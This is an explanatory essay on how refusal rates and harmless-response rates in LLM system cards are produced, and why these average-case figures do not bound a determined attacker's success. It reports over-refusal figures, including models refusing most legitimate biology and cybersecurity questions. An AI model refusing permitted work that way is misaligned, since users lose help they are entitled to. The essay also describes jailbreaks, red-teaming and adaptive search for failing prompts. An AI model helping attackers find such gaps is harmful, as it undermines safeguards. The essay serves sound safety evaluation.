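# What a Language Model's Refusal Rate Shows About Its Resistance to Determined Attackers

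## What does a refusal rate measure?

Companies that offer large language models forbid some uses, including help with weapons, fraud, child abuse and attacks on computer systems. To check whether a model declines such requests, testers send it a list of harmful prompts, and a human or an automated judge decides whether it declined each one. The *refusal rate* is the share it declined. Developers publish this figure, or a similar one, in the *system card*, a report on testing that accompanies a new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported values between roughly 96% and 99% for the five models it compared in June 2026.

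A refusal rate may or may not measure how hard a model is to misuse, depending on how testers produce it and whose behaviour their prompts imitate.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model that has only been through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, does not consistently decline any kind of request. Developers then use *refusal training*, adjusting the model with examples and feedback until it is likely to decline harmful requests. Two techniques are common: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces much of the human feedback. Both change how probable each reply is rather than giving the model a list of forbidden requests, so the same model can decline a request in one wording and answer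 it in another.

A *safety classifier* is an automated system, separate from the model, that reads prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that, according to the company's description reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and "distillation", the copying of a model's abilities into another model. When the cybersecurity classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the relevant safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners. A refusal rate can therefore describe a model alone or a model together with its classifiers, and readers need to know which.

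### From a list of prompts to a percentage

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole procedure for a public benchmark (a standard test) from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics.

To decide what counts as failure, the designers first defined 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to privacy, and specified which replies are acceptable in each. A reply about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for example, may describe them but may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. A reply can pass without being a refusal. Generic information that a search engine would turn up is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent, and on medical or legal questions a disclaimer is enough.

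Three contractors supplied 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. MLCommons keeps the official half secret because a developer who had the prompts could train a model on them and raise its score without making it safer on new ones. The tester sends each prompt to the model and records a single reply, so the test does not measure how the model behaves over a longer exchange.

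A judge then labels every reply. People usually give the most trustworthy labels, but they are slow and hard to keep consistent, so MLCommons uses a jury of several language models and has human raters check a small sample. It also keeps the make-up of the jury secret, because a developer who had the same jury could use it as a filter and get a perfect score even if the system weren't perfectly safe.

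The last step is an average. Let r be 1 when the judge finds a reply harmless and 0 when it does not. Over n prompts the score is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

and MLCommons converts the results into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

The judging deserves the most suspicion of all these steps. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) through four sets of prompts and had a Llama model and a Qwen model label the replies. The correlation between the two judges was 0.990 on how often each model refused harmless prompts, but only 0.356 on how often it gave harmful help. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama judge found harmful replies to 0.11% of toxic prompts and the Qwen judge to 1.12%. The disputes were mostly over partial help, such as indirect help or help with a warning attached. One author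 labelled 50 disputed cases by hand and reported agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. If the judges' labels differed in every case, those counts can't both be right unless the author scored agreement on a coarser scale, so the check does not settle which judge to trust. Deciding whether a reply that was not a refusal did any harm is much harder than spotting a refusal, and near the top of the scale a change of judge can move the figure as much as a change of model.

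### The scores of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains a typical result from a *single-turn* test, in which each prompt is one request that gets one reply. The requests are harmful or clearly break Anthropic's usage policy, and they span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which it determined that the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. This is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it counts safe redirections as well as outright refusals. Anthropic also reports the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined.

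| Model | Harmless rate, API | Harmless rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 98.51% (± 0.14) | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | – | 0.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 98.79% (± 0.09) | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% (± 0.24) | – | 0.01% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% (± 0.13) | 98.29% (± 0.11) | 0.40% | 0.91% |

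The API lets outside programmers connect their own software to the model, and here it is used with no standing instructions. Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, adds a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

On the API, about 3 in every 100 test prompts drew a reply that Anthropic counted as helping with the harm, and on claude.ai about 3 in 200. Anthropic does not say beside these figures how many prompts it used, or who or what judged the replies. Four months earlier, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 put the baseline set at 6,000 handwritten prompts, but Anthropic has since revised the set. Anthropic describes the score as a measure of how reliably the model declines or safely redirects such requests. It calls the Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule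 from its models. It makes no claim here about people who set out to defeat the safeguards, a subject covered with other methods in a separate chapter of the current card.

The scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 0.15 points, which is within the margins of error, although only Fable 5 ran with its classifiers on. Anthropic credits those classifiers with making a general release safe, so the overall score barely reflects the safeguard that mattered most to the release decision. This is probably because most of the 16 policy areas lie outside the few subjects that the new classifiers cover, and the model alone already declined most blunt requests within those subjects.

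The average also gives every prompt the same weight, so a dosing tip lowers a model's score as much as a working weapon design does. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored about a point below its predecessor on the API, Anthropic traced most of the drop to exchanges about illegal drugs in which harm-reduction advice extended to specific doses. In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, drugs again accounted for most of a slight dip.

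### Why developers use such tests

Refusal tests take little work to repeat. Once a developer has a list of prompts and a judge, software can run the test on every candidate version during training. Because the prompts stay the same, the results are comparable between versions. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 card that its single-turn tests were "nearly saturated", with Opus 4.6 at 99.64%, but kept them to catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the last.

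Scores are comparable only within the same edition of the test. For the Fable 5 release, Anthropic rewrote its prompts on violence to focus more on planning and logistics and less on rhetoric. It warns that older models' scores may differ from one system card to the next when the test content changes. The drop from Opus 4.6's 99.64% to Fable 5's 96.94% therefore does not show that the newer model is less safe.

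A larger test is not necessarily more informative. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also generated a harder set of 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas, and disguised the intent behind the requests. Opus 4.6 still scored 99.18%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 99.28%. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many prompts, but Anthropic read the replies and found no meaningful difference in safety.

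A model that declined everything would score 100%, so developers also report over-refusal. Comparing the two rates shows how much over-refusal a stricter setting adds. The claude.ai system prompt halved Fable 5's harmful replies and raised its over-refusal rate from 0.01% to 0.49%. For Sonnet 5, the same kind of change raised the harmless rate from 96.65% to 99.20% and over-refusal from 0.59% to 1.54%.

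The trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance largely disappears when comparing different models. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two across 21 models, though that is too few models to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures under 1%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal rates are a poor proxy for safety, but they base this on refusals of harmless prompts. Their toxic prompts were also a fixed list, so their conclusion should not be taken as evidence about determined attackers.

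Over-refusal figures depend just as much on the choice of prompts. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, found that it refused about 35% of the tasks. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 0.01% figure, because Anthropic's harmless prompts are spread over 16 policy areas and it may not count a switch to Opus 4.8 as a refusal if the older model answers. But a biologist with an innocent question would learn little from the 0.01% figure. Anthropic accepts some over-refusal on purpose. For Opus 5.5, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attacks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

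### Whose behaviour the prompts imitate

The over-refusal prompts represent ordinary users, who have harmless purposes. Other users ask openly for harmful help, perhaps out of anger or despair, and may well give up when the model refuses. Motivated attackers want a particular output, expect a refusal, and change their approach until something works.

Harmful test prompts mostly imitate people who ask openly. Ghosh and colleagues write that their prompts represent a "naive" user, who asks directly, and a "knowledgeable" one, who has a basic understanding of AI safety measures and words the request accordingly. They say neither represents "an expert adversarial user" who keeps adjusting requests based on the model's responses. Anthropic's baseline prompts, which are plainly harmful, resemble the naive user's, and its disguised prompts for Opus 4.6 are closer to the knowledgeable user's.

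Multi-turn tests measure a model's behavior over a whole conversation. Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The results can differ a good deal from those on single requests. On suicide and self-harm, where the worry is mostly vulnerable people, Fable 5 on the API gave harmless replies to 99.34% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% (± 14) of conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout 96% of conversations. The two tests apply different standards, so the drop from 99.34% to 58% is not purely an effect of length. Even in multi-turn tests, the simulated user follows a description that experts wrote in advance, whereas an attacker carries what he learns from one failed conversation into the next.

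### Average case and worst case

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that makes safeguards fail. Anthropic also uses the term for custom software around the model and arrangements of several AI agents. A *task-specific jailbreak* unblocks only one task. A *universal jailbreak* unblocks most or all harmful tasks in a domain, and Anthropic worries about it more because attackers can reuse one discovery across the domain. In *red-teaming*, authorised testers act as attackers and try to break safeguards to find their weaknesses. When Anthropic red-teams Fable 5, it measures the effort, expertise and number of attempts an adversary needs, whereas a refusal rate is the percentage of requests on a list that the model refuses.

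Let h(x) be the probability that the model gives harmful help in reply to a prompt x. A refusal rate estimates 1 − E[h(x)], where the expectation E is taken over the population of prompts that the test list represents, so it is an *average-case* figure. A *worst-case* claim is about the maximum of h(x) over all the prompts that an attacker with a given access, skill and budget can find. Suppose there are 10,000 possible prompts, and a model always refuses all but one, which always gets harmful help. Its average refusal rate over those prompts is 99.99%, but an attacker who can find the remaining prompt will always succeed.

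The claim that determined people cannot misuse a model is about the worst case, but the refusal rate, developers' most familiar number, is an average over prompts from people who mostly ask once and openly. How much, if at all, does the refusal rate support the claim, and what evidence would support it more strongly?

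## What would a refusal rate license if users behaved like the test set?

If users behaved like the test set, they would send the same kinds of requests in the same proportions, ask once, and accept whatever answer came back. The test would then be a sample of future requests, and the only question left would be how far the refusal rate in the sample could differ from the rate on those requests.

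### From a score to an upper bound

Let p stand for the average E[h(x)] of the previous section, the probability that a request picked at random from this population draws harmful help. The argument needs one more assumption, that the cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): every prompt, in testing and in use, is a separate random draw from the same population. The number of harmful replies in a test of n prompts, K, then follows the binomial distribution

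P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n.

The observed share k/n is the natural estimate of p, but a lucky sample will make it too low. The Clopper-Pearson method allows for this by finding the value of p at which k or fewer harmful replies would occur only 5% of the time. Any larger p would make such a result even rarer, so this value is the 95% upper bound. The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests, at least 95 in 100 of them would compute a bound no lower than the true p. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to harmful outputs. The method suits rare failures because it works for any number of trials, whereas the usual bell-curve approximation needs many.

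With no harmful replies at all, the calculation takes one line. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful reply to any of them has a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. (Testers who also want a lower limit split the 5% between the two ends, and the rule becomes 3.7/n.)

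The bound shrinks only in proportion to n. To get it down to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts without a single failure, and for 1 in a million about three million. Kaur also calculates the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a spotless result anyway:

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
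| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that helps with 1 harmful request in 10,000 would get a perfect score on it about four times out of five.

The top row of the table shows why Kaur does not dismiss such tests. If the two hypotheses are that a model gives harmful help on 1% of requests or on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower one and should hardly change anyone's mind. So fixed tests of ordinary size can provide a good deal of evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred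 requests, but very little about failures that happen once in a hundred thousand. Kaur acknowledges that the derivation is elementary. The harm rates are assumed, so the table shows what tests of a given size could detect, not how actual models rank.

### 407 of 410

Anthropic reports a result in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card that shows how much the i.i.d. assumption matters. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, each one long attempt at one flaw. This result is the share of harmful test cases that a safeguard caught, which has the same form as a refusal rate but is not strictly one.

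Three misses in 410 is a miss rate of 0.7%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 1.9%, if the 410 episodes are independent.

The 410 runs are almost certainly not independent. The benchmark contains 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on each vulnerability five times in each of two setups. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Anthropic doesn't explain the total, but 41 × 5 × 2 is 410, so it looks like ten runs per vulnerability. Those ten runs share the same code and the same patch, and the model probably tries similar things each time. If the safeguards catch one run, they will probably catch the other nine.

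Statisticians call this *clustering*. They measure it by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 when runs in a group are no more alike than runs from different groups and 1 when all runs in a group come out the same. With m runs per group, the *design effect* is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For ten runs per flaw and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 410 episodes are worth about 216. At ρ = 1 they are worth 41.

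It is tempting to put the effective number straight into the Clopper-Pearson formula. Kaur warns against this, since the formula needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In that model each vulnerability has its own miss rate, and those rates vary around the overall p. Anthropic gives no value for ρ, so the best anyone can do is try several. For three misses in 410 episodes the model yields these bounds:

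| Correlation between runs at the same flaw | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 410 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 216 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4.2% |
| approaching 1 | 41 | 7.0% |

The bottom row is close to the 7.3% (3/41) that the rule of three gives for 41 trials with no misses. It is an outer limit because the ten runs at a flaw didn't always agree. If they had, the number of misses would be a multiple of ten, and there were three. The plausible range therefore runs from about 2% to several percent, and the published figures can't narrow it.

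The three misses fell on one, two or three of the 41 flaws, so between 2.4% and 7.3% of the flaws went unflagged in at least one of their ten runs, with an upper bound between 11% and 18%. The 0.7% is the miss rate per run, but the higher rate per flaw is the one that matters to a user who is willing to try ten times.

The method's guarantee applies in full only if testers draw a new case for every trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, does this by starting each test episode from a newly sampled state with its own random disturbances. A benchmark with 41 fixed starting points cannot do this, because even 4,100 runs would all target the same 41 flaws in a single piece of software.

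Anthropic's card cites the safeguards' consistent firing to explain why Fable 5 performs almost the same as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and does not claim a bound. The result of 407 of 410 is good evidence for that explanation. But the flags came after 27 turns on average, in episodes that could run to 300. "Flagged" means that the safeguards fired at some point, which is a weaker result than refusing at the outset.

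The choice of unit affects simpler tests too. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply judged harmful. With the prompt as the unit, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. One of the four prompts produced a harmful reply about half the time. The share of replies that were harmful, which is more relevant to what users receive, is therefore unknown. In a preliminary review of nine developers' public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information about dependence needed for the calculation above.

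### The same prompt twice

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always takes the most probable option, and higher values make less probable options more likely to be chosen. The same harmful prompt can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one prompt from one model, they saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

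*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen sent each of 876 requests from two public lists 20 times to each of four open-weight models, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of chance choices). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. Labels changed more often at higher temperatures. Across the five seeds, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1.0.

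Part of this instability depends on how changes are counted. Some changes were only between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen reduced the labels to two, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label partial answers received. Instability was also more common where the rules are vague. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the large commercial models whose developers publish system cards.

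Larsen concludes that one reply per prompt is not enough. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time, and he recommends at least three replies per prompt, with more at higher temperatures. That is good advice for finding out whether the model refuses a particular prompt, but it matters much less for estimating the average refusal rate. If testers draw prompts at random and take one reply to each under the settings that users will have, p already includes the chance in each reply, so the binomial calculation doesn't change. Three replies to each of 1,000 prompts would tighten the estimate a little, but 3,000 different prompts would tighten it more.

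Repeated sampling does cause problems for an average in two situations. One is the clustering mistake, when testers count five replies to one prompt as five independent trials. The other is when the test uses different settings from the service, which could bias the average in either direction. In Larsen's data, the models gave full help least often at the highest temperature, 3.0% of the time, possibly because their answers became too incoherent to be useful.

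Settings can differ in ways that testers rarely record. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, which changes the rounding in the arithmetic and sometimes the reply. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Across 15 models, between 0.00% and 2.39% of results changed. When he reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in an earlier run, 22 changed again with the standard software, and none did with a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. These small effects would be negligible beside a harmful-reply rate of 3% but could be much larger than a rate of 0.01%.

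### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far takes the judge's labels as true. Let s be the share of truly harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. The test then measures

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A judge that misses some harmful replies weakens a clean result. If the judge flags none of n replies, the rule of three bounds s·p, where p is the rate of harmful replies and s is the share of them the judge catches. The upper bound on p is therefore 3/(s·n). A judge that catches half of the harmful replies doubles the bound, so 520 prompts with no flagged replies would support a bound of 1.2% at best.

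False alarms instead raise the measured failure rate, and they dominate it when true failures are rare. Suppose a model really helps with 1 request in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of it will be judge error. Kadadekar's automated scoring picked out 63 candidate cases in which batching seemed to have changed a model's behaviour, but a person who read them found that only 17 were real. Most of the rest came from scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as something new. The correction cut his estimate for the whole set from 0.51% of safety results to about 0.16%. One reviewer did all the reading, so the corrected figure is also uncertain.

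Judges also disagree with each other, as Al Hasan and Biswas found when they compared two. Larsen had a Llama model and a Claude model label the same 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. They differed on the figure that matters most, the share of replies that gave full help, which was 5.6% according to the Llama judge and 8.3% according to the Claude judge. The Claude judge also sometimes contradicted itself. For 154 prompts, a model had given exactly the same reply five times, and the Claude judge gave those identical replies mixed labels for 9 of the prompts.

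The confidence intervals that developers report with their scores usually account only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes. A test with 100,000 prompts and a mediocre judge will therefore produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. To account for the judge's errors, testers need people to label a random sample of replies, including many that the judge passed as harmless, and then estimate s and f from those labels.

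### The operational profile

Software engineers have long estimated a program's reliability by running it on inputs and counting failures, which assumes that users behave like the test set. They call the expected mix of real inputs the *operational profile*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that the test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation. They describe reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and note that two users of the same program may have very different experiences of it. They knew of no way to test in one environment and predict reliability in another.

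Software tests depend more than bridge tests do on matching actual use. An engineer can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry and infer that it will survive ordinary traffic, because the strain rises smoothly with the load. Programs and language models fail on specific combinations of inputs, so success on a thousand neighbouring inputs doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

Refusal tests are seldom based on an operational profile. AILuminate uses an equal number of prompts per hazard category, which makes the categories comparable, but users' harmful requests are unlikely to divide so evenly. The weights can change the result a lot. Suppose a model gives harmful help to 0.1% of requests about weapons and 5% of requests about drugs. With equal weights, its harm rate is 2.55%. The same model's rate is 4.51% if nine in ten real requests concern drugs, and 0.59% if nine in ten concern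 weapons. Anyone who knows the real mix can reweight results published by category, but can't reweight a single average.

Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result on prompts from a test distribution Q bounds the harm rate under Q, but not under the real distribution P unless something links the two, because all the failures might lie in a region that users sample constantly and the test hardly ever samples. Kaur then compared two public lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries from an open collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the lists scored 0.18, and the lists scored 0.057 against the real queries. But the real queries were mostly ordinary use, which lists of harmful prompts are not meant to resemble. The relevant comparison for a refusal rate is between the test prompts and the harmful requests that people send, and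 Kaur knows of no large public collection of deliberate attacks that would make it possible.

A developer is better placed than an outside researcher to build a representative test set, because it could draw prompts at random from the harmful requests in its own logs. That sample would be the closest thing to an operational profile that anyone has. But the developer would need a classifier or a reviewer to find the harmful requests, and would miss the ones that look innocent. The sample would also describe past users, which is acceptable only if users don't change their requests in response to the model. That assumption fails once some of them start to search for weaknesses.

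### Where testing runs out

Even with the right profile, testing has limits, as software engineers found decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if an observer starts with no view about a program's reliability and sees it run without failure for some period, they should give it even odds of running for another period of the same length. Similarly, after 520 clean prompts, someone who began by thinking every harm rate equally likely should put the chance of another 520 clean ones at about one half. Stronger confidence has to come from outside the test, such as from knowledge of how the system works, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that few such beliefs about software had enough evidence behind them.

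In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long such testing would take for aircraft systems. If a system's probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, a single test copy would take over a million years on average to fail once, and even 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. The profession has partly accepted this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends testing on statistical samples for its most critical class of software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

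Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect. A developer can send 100,000 prompts in parallel and have the replies within hours. It could then bound the failure rate at about 1 in 30,000, if it can find that many distinct, realistic prompts and judge the replies accurately. That may be enough evidence for the most common kinds of misuse, but the tolerable failure rate might be far lower for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

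### A small rate and a large number of requests

The tolerable rate of harmful replies depends on the number of requests. If N requests arrive from the tested population and each has probability p of getting a harmful reply, the expected number of harmful replies is N·p. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the formula Butler and Finelli use for a program that runs repeatedly.

If a service receives ten billion requests a year and one in a thousand is harmful in the way the test prompts are, it receives ten million harmful requests. The refusal rate applies only to those, not to all ten billion. If the model helps with 1 in 10,000 of them, the expected result is 1,000 harmful replies a year, yet a test of 10,000 prompts would find no failures more than a third of the time, as Kaur's table shows. If the developer ran 100,000 prompts without a failure, the upper bound of 3 in 100,000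 would still allow an expected 300 harmful replies a year. At a true rate of one in a million, the expected number would be ten, and the service would almost certainly produce at least one.

The same arithmetic applies to the scores in the Fable 5 card. On the API, Anthropic counted 3.06% of replies to its harmful test prompts as harmful, give or take 0.21 points. A developer would therefore expect about 30,600 harmful replies per million requests of that kind, give or take perhaps 2,100. That forecast is useful for planning, for instance, how many staff should review accounts, but estimating how bad the worst replies would be takes other methods.

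A developer whose model gave no harmful reply to 520 prompts could then write the following:

> With 95% confidence, the model will on average give harmful help on no more than 0.57% of harmful requests, if the test prompts were independent random draws from the requests users will send, each user asks once under the test settings, and the judge missed no harmful reply.

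## Why does the inference fail when the user chooses the prompt?

The developer's statement about its 520 prompts assumes that requests are drawn at random from the test population and that a user stops after one refusal. An attacker deliberately violates both conditions by choosing prompts for their chance of working and trying again when the model refuses. The 0.57% bound therefore doesn't apply to him, though it may still be correct for users who meet both conditions.

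### The expected value and the maximum

A refusal rate estimates 1 − A, where A is the expected failure rate E[h(x)], the average chance of harmful help over the population D of prompts that a test represents.

Now take an attacker who can afford B attempts. A strategy is any rule for choosing his next prompt in the light of the replies so far, and Σ is the set of strategies that he has the access, skill and knowledge to carry out. His best chance of success is

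M(B) = max over σ in Σ of P(at least one harmful reply in B attempts)

With a single attempt, M is the highest h(x) among the prompts he knows how to write.

A small average failure rate A does not limit M, the highest failure rate on any single prompt. If a model always gives harmful help on a tiny share ε of D and never on the rest, A equals ε, but anyone who knows one of the failing prompts succeeds every time. If all the failing prompts lie outside D, A is exactly zero, and no number of test prompts drawn from D would reveal the failures.

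Let D be the distribution of prompts in the test and A the model's average failure rate on it. If an attacker sends no prompt more than w times as often as it occurs in D, their chance of success per attempt is at most w·A. For a user whose habits differ a little from the test's, w might be 2 or 10, and a small A still gives a useful limit. For someone who sends only one prompt, w is one divided by that prompt's share of D, and the limit is usually above 100%, so it rules nothing out. To apply a refusal rate to attackers, a developer would therefore need to know how far they can concentrate on prompts where the model tends to fail, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

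### One phrasing in 100,000

Suppose there are 100,000 ways to phrase a harmful request and the model refuses all but one, so its expected failure rate is 0.001%. A tester who draws 1,000 phrasings at random has a (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 300 times lower.

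The table gives the chance of finding the failure for three users who never repeat a phrasing:

| How the user picks phrasings | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| At random from the right 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Someone has told him the phrasing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model and its refusal rate are the same in all three rows. The user in the middle row has only a rough idea of where to look, but that is enough to raise their chance of success from 1% to 100%.

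Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the reverse inference does work. If a powerful adversary tries to make a system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance.

In one way, the toy example makes an attacker's search harder than it would be in practice. It has only one failing prompt, and near misses don't help him find it. In a real model, phrasings close to a failing one probably fail more often than others, and an attacker can sometimes tell from a partial answer that he is getting close.

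### How much faster a search finds rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared sampling with searching on two simulated tasks. In one, a trained program drove a car round a track and failed if the car hit a wall. In the other, a program had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. Each run, or episode, had a starting condition, which was the shape of the track or the posture of the body.

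The random tester drew starting conditions from their ordinary distribution until something failed. The searching tester first trained a predictor on data left over from the program's own training, when earlier and weaker versions had failed often. It then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until it found one. The researchers tested five programs per task. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find a failure, with the expected running time:

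| Task | Random testing | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Even so, the search was 27 and 61 times faster.

The humanoid program's failure rate, about 1 in 110,000, is almost the same as in the toy example. A random tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than it took to train the program. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid program. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not show which was the most reliable. Developers have the same difficulty when several models score close to 100% on a refusal test.

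The researchers also tried a third tester, which replayed the starting conditions on which the program had failed during training. On the humanoid task it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures in one program, because that program had learned to handle the replayed cases while still failing on others. A test set of old jailbreaks can miss failures for the same reason.

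The sizes of the speed-ups do not carry over to language models. A simulator can detect a fall with certainty, but a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and an outside attacker has no record of the model's failures in training. The method also assumes that weaker versions of a model fail in ways related to how the final one fails. On the other hand, the search was limited to starting conditions that the simulator could produce by chance, whereas a user can type any prompt.

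### Attacks designed for the defence

A search works even better when the attacker tailors it to the specific safeguard. Research on image classifiers had shown this before chatbots were common. An *adversarial example* is an image changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but a classifier labels it wrongly. To make one, attackers usually use the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. They follow the gradient step by step until the label changes.

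By 2018 many papers had proposed defences and reported that gradient attacks failed against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that had appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless. Standard attacks failed to find the images that would fool the classifier, although those images still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked out how to approximate the missing information and, within the limits each paper had set for its attacker, defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the defences, used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on the attacked images.

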